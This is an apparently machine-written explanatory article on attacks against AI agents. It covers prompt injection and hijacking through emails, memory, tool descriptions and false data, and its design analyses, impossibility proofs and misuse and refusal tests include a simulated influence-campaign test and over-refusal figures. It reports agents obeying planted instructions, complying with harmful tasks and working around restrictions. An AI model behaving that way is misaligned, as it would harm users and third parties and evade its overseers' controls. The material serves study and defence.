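# Attacks on AI Agents: Misuse, Hijacking and Stolen Access

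## What it means to attack an AI agent rather than the computer it runs on

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, a program that takes in and produces text, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how an agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result, adjusts, and repeats until it completes the task or needs something from a person. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells agents that write code, manage files and work across several applications.

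Attacks on AI agents are a computer security problem, but many involve no break-in. The agent already has access to its user's email, files or accounts, and it reads text that strangers wrote. An attacker who can steer what the agent does with that access does not need to steal a password.

### The parts of an agent

An assistant that reads and answers its user's email is a simple AI agent. Its language model does the reading and writing, but a model cannot open a mailbox on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its standing instructions, controls what text it receives and runs the actions it chooses. The harness also gives the model tools, which in this case are functions for searching the inbox, sending a message, looking up a contact and checking the calendar. It may also keep a memory, a store of notes that lasts between sessions, such as a note that the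 accountant wants invoices as PDFs. Permissions determine which actions run immediately, which wait for the user's approval and which never run. In Anthropic's apps, for instance, a user can let Claude read the calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. All of this runs on a host system, such as a laptop, a company network or a cloud service.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) built a mock assistant much like this one before such products were on sale. It had tools for web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. The researchers gave it only prepared content, so it could not interact with real systems.

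Suppose the user asks the assistant to deal with the morning's routine messages. The harness combines the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one block of text and passes it to the model. The model calls the inbox tool, and the harness runs the call and adds the new messages to the block. On the next pass, the model drafts a reply and calls the sending tool. The harness checks the permission and sends the reply. By then the block contains text from the developer, the tools' suppliers, the user and everyone who wrote to the user that morning, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow.

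### Breaking in, and using access the agent already has

An attacker who wants to steal a user's mail by attacking the host has to break in, for example by guessing a password, exploiting an unpatched flaw in the mail server, or putting malware on the user's laptop. If an AI agent handles the user's mail, the attacker can instead send an email containing text that reads as an instruction to forward recent correspondence to an outside address. A vulnerable model follows the instruction. The attacker never has to log in, because the forwarding request comes from the agent, which the mail server already authorizes to send mail.

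This makes the theft hard to detect afterwards. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, when planted text gets an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related kind of abuse, in which each tool call is within the agent's permissions and only the purpose is unauthorized. A check that evaluates one action at a time would allow all of these actions.

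The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made a similar distinction when it sought public comment on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms, and focuses on risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system. CAISI lists separately the harm an agent does with no attacker involved, for example by working around a restriction to finish its task. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting.

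An attack on an agent can also become an attack on its host. If the email assistant could also run commands on the laptop, a planted instruction to download and start a program would give the attacker access to the laptop itself. The harness is also software, with ordinary bugs. Anthropic received reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, processed settings files from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted that project, so a stranger's commands could run at start-up without any involvement from the model. Anthropic fixed this by leaving such files unread until the user had agreed.

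### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want harmful content or help that the developer has tried to make the model refuse to give. NIST (2025) calls this goal misuse enablement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A typical example is a user who asks the email assistant to write a convincing message in a bank's name, urging the reader to confirm account details. The attacker receives the text and decides what to do with it. A jailbreak is an input written to get past a model's restrictions.

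Other attackers want to use the agent against third parties. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test case, written by CAISI staff, in which the agent finds everyone its user is due to meet and sends each of them a personal email. The email links to supposed meeting notes, but the link could lead to a site the attacker controls. The recipients know the sender and are expecting the meeting, so they are more likely to trust the message than one from a stranger.

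The remaining goal is to exploit the user's own information, accounts and work. An assistant with access to the inbox can pass on a two-factor login code. One with access to cloud storage can send out the files, and in the most severe of CAISI's test cases it also deletes the originals and emails the user a ransom demand. Harm to the user's work can be harder to notice than theft. Greshake and colleagues suggested that an assistant could hide certain emails or give a false summary of a correspondent's message, and a user who relies on the summary may never open the original.

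NIST instead sorts attacks by what fails in the system: its availability, its integrity, its privacy, or the restrictions on its use. That suits an engineer deciding what to protect. Sorting by who bears the harm is more useful to a reader who wants to know what is at stake, though a single attack can fall under two headings. Greshake and colleagues built an attack that abused the user's account and put other people at risk in the same step. Their mock email client received a message with planted instructions, read the address book and sent the same message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same.

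### Who the attacker is

The agent's own user can be the attacker. Asking an agent for harmful content or harmful actions is called direct misuse, whether the user asks plainly or uses a jailbreak. A user whose request is refused can rephrase it as often as the provider allows. The user may also be someone other than the agent's owner. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, serves many customers, and any of them might try to use it for something the shop never intended.

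An outsider who can write something the agent will read has the disadvantage of not being able to converse with it, but the advantage that the agent's user suspects nothing. *SoK* (2026), a review of the ways into agent systems, gives the examples of a website's author, a document's owner and an online service that returns crafted responses. None of them needs an account with the agent's provider. Some attackers leave text on a page that an agent may find while searching, while others email it directly to the target. Planted instructions can also affect later sessions. In one of Greshake and colleagues' experiments, the assistant saved such instructions to its memory and went back to normal after a reset, but followed them again in a new session after the user asked it to look up the previous conversation.

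The supplier of a tool or add-on can attack an agent from inside the system. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) lists the forms these components can take, including plugins, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) and servers for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to outside tools and data. Volunteers write many of these components and share them through public registries. A malicious component can contain hostile code, which is an old problem in software. It can also contain hostile text, because the harness gives the model the tool's description, and a security review that inspects only code will miss that text. If the tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change it after the user has approved it.

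The email assistant may depend on several such firms. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the companies that deploy an agent from those that provide its tools or its harness. A tool from an honest supplier can still deliver malicious content. In Anthropic's example, a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub passes every malware check but then delivers a file in which an outside attacker has planted instructions.

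### Prompt injection

A prompt is the text a model receives, and prompt injection means getting text into it that overrides the instructions of someone entitled to give them. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison has since credited with coining the term. In September, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a passage, obeyed a command inside it instead. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", which caught on that month. His *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which text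 typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design they had then.

In those first examples, the attacker was the person typing. NIST calls this direct prompt injection, in which the system's main user supplies text that overrides the developer's higher-ranking instructions. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023. In this form, an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow in untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote. CAISI calls the attack agent hijacking when it makes an agent take harmful actions.

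Definitions of prompt injection still vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when a third party misleads the model, which excludes direct injection. Anthropic has used "direct injection" more broadly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. Among its routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic called this a direct injection because the text came in through the user. It was not one by NIST's definition, because the user was the victim. It seems better to classify this case by who wrote the text. An outsider wrote it and the user only pasted it in, so the attack is more like a poisoned email than a user trying to misuse the agent.

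### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. In CAISI's tests, each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one. An average over many scenarios gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing an archive, so CAISI recommends also reporting results for each malicious task.

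An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of tries, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. Real tries are rarely independent (some tasks fail nearly every time, however often the attacker repeats them), but the success rate for a single try can still understate the danger when attackers can easily repeat an attack.

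A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts to the particular model or defence, as a determined criminal would. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, to develop new attacks for a model that had resisted the old ones well. The best new attack succeeded about seven times as often as the best old one. A good result on a static test is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who is willing to experiment.

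### What each kind of evidence can show

A researcher can analyse an agent's design by tracing what text can reach the model and what actions the model can set off, then working out what an attacker would gain if the model followed the wrong instruction. This can reveal a danger before anyone has exploited it, but it doesn't show how often the model would comply. Proposed defences often lack test results too. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard against it. For 382 of them, the sources offered no test of the safeguard against that attack.

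An attack success rate from a controlled test applies only to the model, harness, tools and attacks tested. Comparing rates across companies is risky because, as Anthropic noted in April 2026, companies test their own agents by their own methods, with no independent verification and no rigorous common standard for resistance to prompt injection. A high rate proves that the attacks work, but a low rate deserves more suspicion because the testers may only have run out of ideas. NIST warns that evaluations can miss weaknesses that people with more time, money or luck could exploit.

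A demonstration against a real product shows that the weakness existed in that version on that day. Greshake and colleagues got Microsoft's Bing Chat to follow instructions hidden in a web page open in the browser, using pages stored on their own machines so that no one else would encounter them. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, also worked, but it was much less effective in larger programs, which a single successful demonstration would not have shown. They left open whether it would be practical against real projects.

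Only field records, such as incident reports and company disclosures, can show that somebody used an attack against people who had not agreed to a test, and what harm it did. These records probably undercount attacks, because a hijacked agent can leave the same log entries as one doing its job. Counts of published attacks cannot correct for this. Truong-Le and colleagues separate attacks seen in the wild from those shown in a sandbox or described only in theory, and they caution that their totals reflect the literature, not how common an attack is. Attacks through tools and their descriptions make up the largest class in their review, 70 of 284, but this may reflect what researchers chose to study more than what criminals do.

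## What analysis of agent designs says an attacker can gain

Analysts of agent designs usually assume that the model will follow a planted instruction. *SoK* states as a rule that anyone who runs an agent should expect the model to follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Current models refuse many such instructions, but analysts still assume the worst because of how language models read text.

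### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the email assistant's model reads its combined block of text, software splits the block into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) points out that the same table is used for all text, so "send" becomes the same numbers whether the user or a stranger typed it. The model's later layers combine information from across the block, and the model uses the result to choose its next tool call. A stranger's email can therefore affect whether the assistant sends mail.

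A developer can partly protect a model by putting markers around each email and training the model to ignore commands between them. But the markers are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will ignore the commands.

Ignoring every instruction that didn't come from the user would also be impractical. A user might reasonably tell the assistant to do whatever the accountant's latest email asks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, notes that users often give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to find the rest as it works. Tool descriptions and skills also depend on the model following text the user never wrote. So the model has to judge which instructions it finds are legitimate, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

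### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named this kind of problem long before language models. It tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

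Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, but no way to specify which one it was using. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the user must give the compiler one for the output file, and a user who has none for the billing file cannot provide it.

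The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it holds the user's authority to send mail, and a stranger can supply the text that names a recipient. The compiler's programmer could decide in advance which authority each write should use, but the assistant's model decides during the task, from text that mixes the user's wishes with the stranger's.

For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do little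 more than the stranger could, which is to email the user.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Separating commands from data prevents SQL injection because a database executes commands but only stores or looks up data. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction to enforce, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to give instructions priority, or marking which passages are data, is an attempt to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

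Lecture slides from UT Austin still put SQL injection and prompt injection in the same old class of bug. That seems fair as a description of the cause, since both begin with untrusted input in the wrong place. The comparison becomes dangerous when a developer infers that prompt injection has an equivalent fix, buys a product sold as that fix and takes no other precautions. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had defences against it.

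### What an attacker needs

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant meets all three because its inbox holds both private mail and strangers' messages, and it can send email to outside recipients.

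If the user gives the assistant a separate mailbox that receives only newsletters, an attacker can steal little private data from it. But the assistant also loses most of its purpose, and a planted instruction could still make it send a scam in the user's name.

Removing the untrusted content is hard. Even if the user restricts the assistant to mail from people in the address book, those contacts forward things that strangers wrote. In the mock worm that Greshake and colleagues built, each new victim received the malicious message from somebody they knew.

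Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent far less useful, as he wrote in a June 2026 entry under *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. For example, an assistant that drafts replies for the user to send would still save time. But disabling the sending tool may not be enough, because data can also leave when a program requests an image from a website or when the user clicks a link the assistant wrote.

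A user can also create the dangerous combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. One tool may read private files and another fetch web pages, and each supplier may have tested its own tool carefully without knowing about the other.

Willison's conditions apply to theft. Source-and-sink analysis, which security engineers have long used on ordinary software, covers other harms too. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the email assistant, incoming messages and calendar invitations are sources. Its sinks include some actions that seem harmless:

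| Sink | What a planted instruction could achieve | Which of Willison's conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sending mail to any address | The attacker receives private messages or login codes | All three |
| Sending mail to contacts | A scam arrives in the user's name | Untrusted content and outside communication |
| Deleting mail, if the assistant has a tool for it | The user loses work | Untrusted content |
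| Summarising mail | The user acts on a false account | Untrusted content |
| Saving notes to memory | The attack continues in later sessions | Untrusted content |

Blocking outside communication would stop only the attacks in the first two rows. Removing every source would stop them all, but an email assistant has to read incoming mail to be useful. A designer therefore has to work mostly on the sinks, removing some and putting conditions on others.

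The alternative is to inspect the sources and filter out attacks. OpenAI doubts that filtering can be the main defence, because the most effective attacks it sees now resemble how con artists deceive people. A filter then has to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds whether or not the worker spots the lie.

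### Two taxonomies

Agents with many tools can have long lists of sinks, which researchers have tried to organise. *SoK* names seven attacker goals and divides them into enablers, which increase an attacker's leverage, and outcomes, which do the damage. The enablers are unauthorised access, persistence and supply-chain compromise. The outcomes are data theft, wasted resources and fraud. Subverting the agent's integrity, which includes bypassing its safety rules, can be either. Suppose an attacker plants a note in the email assistant's memory in March and receives the user's invoices in April. The note is the enabler and the theft is the outcome, so a defender who looks only for outcomes would find nothing until April.

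*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and groups the threats into 32 families. It classifies each family by the part of the agent affected, such as its goals, reasoning, memory or tools, and also records the boundary the attack crosses and the security property it violates. This helps an engineer responsible for one component, but it gives less information about the victim, since corrupted memory could lead to a stolen file or to a scam against a stranger.

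Here is roughly how both taxonomies fit the three goals that the previous section set out:

| Attacker's goal | *SoK* | Baek and colleagues (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content or help | Safety bypass; writing scams, which it counts as fraud | Safety and policy bypass |
| Using the agent against third parties | Fraud against other people | Threats that spread between agents; unsafe physical actions |
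| Exploiting the user's information, accounts and work | Data theft; unauthorised access; fraud through the user's accounts; wasted resources | Leaks from memory; abuse of credentials; unauthorised actions |
| None of these on its own | Persistence; supply-chain compromise | Extraction of the developer's instructions; overloaded oversight; misaligned behaviour |

Most of the entries in the last row are means to an end. For example, an attacker rarely wants persistence for its own sake. Extracting the developer's confidential instructions is an exception, because the victim is the developer, whom the three goals leave out. Wasted resources also fit the goals awkwardly, because either the user or the company that provides the agent may pay for them. Misaligned behaviour may involve no attacker, and Baek and colleagues include it only where somebody causes it deliberately or could exploit it.

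### False facts in place of instructions

An attacker can also give the agent false information instead of new instructions. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the accountant's latest invoice, and an attacker gets it to accept the wrong bank details as the accountant's. The assistant then follows the user's instruction, but the money goes to the attacker.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trusted from untrusted data in what an agent reads. In an email, the mail service records who sent the message, so the agent has reason to rely on that field. The sender controls the body and can write anything there. The model receives both in the same stream and may mistake a claim in the body for a fact that the mail service supplied. A careful human reader can check a suspicious claim against the sender's address,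 but in this attack, the attacker has falsified the agent's view of the address itself.

A defence that looks for commands hidden in data will find none in such a message. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data. Baek and colleagues describe how an agent may store a false fact in its memory and later retrieve it as trusted evidence. They also describe how a memory shared by several agents can pass the false fact to agents that never processed the attacker's text.

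### The dispute over whether anyone can remove the weakness

In December 2025 OpenAI updated the defences of Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expected to keep reducing the risk by finding new attacks itself and training its models against them, but called firm guarantees "challenging".

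The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. Scams exploit human inattention and trust, and training can make people more careful. Prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in a product, so the company selling it is responsible for the fix. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, argued in Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that hunting for attacks catches obvious failures but does not change the underlying dynamic.

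The objection is right about responsibility. The comparison is also weakened because an attacker, unlike a con artist, can rehearse on a copy of the target, in this case the victim's agent. But it doesn't follow that a technical flaw must have a complete technical fix. In its later analogy with the customer-service worker, OpenAI uses the same comparison to make the designer responsible for limiting the damage when deception works.

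Pant and colleagues try to prove that nothing inside the stream shared by trusted and untrusted text can guarantee perfect prevention. They require an agent's security decisions, such as whether to permit a tool call, to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how its author encoded it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from the model's internal numbers is ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV* measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a *TV* of 0.98, even the best method is wrong 1% of the time. They then show that untrusted text enters the computation behind security decisions, and argue that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour across endlessly many ways of encoding the same meaning.

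This supports OpenAI's pessimism about guarantees, with two reservations. First, the overlap is certain only for single tokens, because the same words occur in instructions and in data. Pant and colleagues assume it for the model's later layers, which take context into account. Second, the proof gives no reason to expect frequent failures, because even a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be imperfect.

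*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another impossibility result, for protective software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. If the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave prompts on the boundary between safe and unsafe unchanged. This follows by continuity, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to the boundary and the software changes none of them. The result is narrow, since it doesn't apply to filters that block some prompts outright, checks on the model's output, or human review.

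Neither proof rules out protection outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data, and recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate program permits or blocks each action under a policy that outside content cannot loosen. That policy has to adapt to each task, and the paper treats doing this securely as an open research problem. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current models, but possible for agents with deliberately limited tasks. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant commits to two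 steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss, before it reads any calendar entry. A malicious entry then cannot add a recipient or a third step, but it can still change the email's contents, for example by inserting false information.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) has since proved guarantees of this kind and checked the proofs with software. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the twin could also leak. For example, if the user has authorised the assistant to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains it through a planted instruction gains nothing extra, since a genuine request would have produced it. The attacker does gain something if the planted instruction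 makes the assistant send a password reset code, because the twin would never send one.

The main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if it permanently loses every tool a planted instruction could call, no later than when it first reads untrusted text. This holds even if the attacker chooses which text the model obeys and when, provided that each planted instruction makes a single tool call on a schedule set in advance. If the agent instead gives up its sending tool one step after reading the stranger's email, the attacker can use the tool in between.

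This guarantee makes the assistant less useful, because an assistant that loses its sending tool on reading the first email cannot answer that email. The theorem covers leaks, so it does not rule out an attack that deletes files and discloses nothing. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, which excludes agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, such as the email assistant in the previous section. Even with good restrictions, somebody has to decide what the user meant to allow. For example, "Deal with the routine messages" does not settle whether the assistant may answer the landlord. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that some security decisions still need a model, and that no algorithm can fully resolve an ambiguous request.

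Anthropic made a more optimistic claim in August 2026, reporting a commissioned test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically in place of constant human approval. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such screening could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job. Even if the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes in about one such test in twenty. The result is strong evidence that the known attacks had become much less effective, but it does not guarantee that every attack will fail.

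On balance, OpenAI's concession seems right for a general-purpose assistant that reads text from strangers and keeps its capabilities while reading it. For a narrow task, though, a designer can already rule out particular harms, usually by giving up some of the agent's usefulness.

### Possible attacks and actual ones

None of this reasoning shows how often attacks happen. In a taxonomy, a threat that someone has only imagined can take up as much space as one that criminals use every week. Baek and colleagues warn that a documented threat has not necessarily been demonstrated. They looked for experiments that attacked an agent and released materials for others to inspect, and kept 22 studies. Sixteen of these were on single agents, although many of the threat families they describe involve several agents working together.

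Analyzing an agent's design doesn't show how often the model will obey an attacker. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no figures, so an estimate has to come from experiments.

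## Tests of agents given harmful tasks by their own users

To test direct misuse, a tester poses as a dishonest user and gives an agent a harmful task and the tools to carry it out. The test usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions cannot reach real people or systems. The tester then checks what the agent did.

A grader can judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful by reading it, but an agent's final message can be misleading. Suppose a user tells the email assistant to send threats to a former colleague. In one run, the assistant looks up the address, sends two messages and then declines to write a third. In another, it agrees to help but calls the wrong tool and sends nothing. Only the first run did any harm, even though it ended in a refusal, so testers have to examine the tool calls as well as the text.

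*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), was an early test of how agents respond when their own users give them harmful tasks. The researchers wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and expanded them to 440 by varying the prompts. Each task takes several steps and uses harmless imitations of real tools. The researchers scored refusals separately from how much of the task the agent completed. They also wrote harmless versions of the tasks to measure how well a model worked when it had no reason to refuse.

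The leading models of 2024 complied with many of the malicious requests without any jailbreak. Simple jailbreak templates, adapted from ones for chatbots, made them comply more often, and the jailbroken agents could still finish tasks of several steps. The researchers checked this because a jailbreak can also confuse a model, which would leave the agent of little use to a criminal. Those models are now obsolete, so the results don't show how often current agents refuse.

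### Why testers include permitted tasks

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on harmful tasks but be useless. The danger of refusing too much is greatest in dual-use work, where the same action can serve a defender or an attacker. Both security engineers and attackers, for example, scan company networks for weak points. Developers often decide what to allow by making a rough judgment about whether an action is more common in defense or attack. Anthropic allows Claude Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often part of an attack.

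To see whether a model draws such a line well, testers must give it tasks from both sides. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of this kind. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published when the model is released. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all customers and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users.

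The testers ran the model in Claude Code, with its standard tools and instructions but without the additional safeguards that may protect the product in use. They gave it 61 forbidden requests, including requests for malware and for software to monitor people without their consent. Another 61 were sensitive but permitted, such as requests to test websites for vulnerabilities or to analyse the output of an authorised security test. They ran each request ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs per model.

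| Model | Forbidden coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests helped with | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.71% |

In the coding test, Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 forbidden runs, compared with about 100 for Opus 5. It failed to help in about 10 of the permitted runs, compared with 2 for Opus 5.

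Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how common malicious requests are. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are malicious and that the models behave as they did in the test. Mythos 5.1 would refuse about seven more malicious requests than Opus 5, but it would also fail about 1,300 more legitimate users. A company might still accept this if those seven requests could do enough damage. The real numbers would differ, partly because the testers chose permitted requests that look suspicious, and most legitimate requests don't.

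Developers sometimes can't make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. However, Mythos 5 refused as many forbidden requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones, which suggests that it was better at telling them apart.

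Small differences in the table mean little, because ten runs of the same request are not independent. The gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on forbidden requests is equivalent to about four of the 61 requests, and the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 is equivalent to about a quarter of one request.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Mythos 5.1's 59 failures could come from about six requests that it almost always carried out, or from all 61 requests if it carried out each about one time in ten. In the first case, a user with one of those six aims would get help immediately, and other users would get none. In the second, a user who made the same request ten times would have roughly a 64% chance of getting help at least once, if the attempts were independent. A developer would fix the first problem by training on particular kinds of request, but would have to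 make the model refuse more consistently to fix the second.

### Harmful tasks on a computer

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, or by entering commands in a terminal. Anthropic tested models with these tools on 112 harmful tasks in a sandbox. The tasks covered surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and distributing harmful content, and large-scale abuse.

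Mythos 5.1 refused 96 of the 112 tasks (85.71%) and failed to refuse the other 16. Opus 5 refused 93.75%, equivalent to 105 tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven because Anthropic averaged Opus 5's results with and without extended reasoning, whereas Mythos 5.1 always reasoned before acting.

Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in the coding test and the highest in this one. A model's level of caution evidently varies with the kind of work, so a company choosing an agent to operate its computers would learn little from a coding score. It would also want to know how often Opus 5 refuses legitimate computer tasks. All 112 tasks in this test are harmful, so a high refusal rate could reflect either good judgement or general reluctance.

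### Simulated influence campaigns

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help with a harmful task. Anthropic also measures how much the model could help if it didn't refuse, because a jailbreak might one day get past its training. To do this, Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less training to avoid harm.

One such test concerns influence operations, which are covert campaigns to change what people believe or how they behave. Anthropic set up simulated social media platforms and gave the variant tools to open accounts, publish posts and follow the results. It asked the variant to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks. The platforms sometimes banned accounts or limited how often they could post, so the agent had to adapt to keep the campaign going.

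The campaign was supposed to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate in one scenario, and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty, which differed in the number of false personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. At the hardest level, the variant of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 out of 32 for the first scenario and 28.5 for the second. The equivalent variant of Mythos 5 had scored 24.0 and 23.5, and that of Opus 5 23.5 and 26.0.

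These scores fall in the range Anthropic associates with the second of its two tiers of manipulation risk. A model reaches the first tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second if it can run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

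Anthropic nonetheless called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and the targets were users simulated by Claude. Only a study with people could measure whether a person would come to trust the agent or would still hold a new belief weeks later.

The second reason is a good one for doubting the agent's ability to persuade people, but it doesn't affect the rest of the result. Anthropic accepts that the variant can do the operational work of a campaign, such as managing accounts and recovering from bans. A propagandist who already knows how to persuade people might find that part the most useful. Also, a test on which a model scores near the maximum can't show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test.

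The fully trained models refused both campaigns. But the scenarios are easy to recognise because their purpose is explicit and they clearly break Anthropic's rules.

### Attempts to talk a model out of refusing

OpenAI scores its agents somewhat differently from Anthropic, so the two companies' rates are not comparable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "safe completions", meaning responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. A model can succeed by refusing or by doing only the harmless part of a request. This avoids rewarding a flat refusal where a partial answer would be better.

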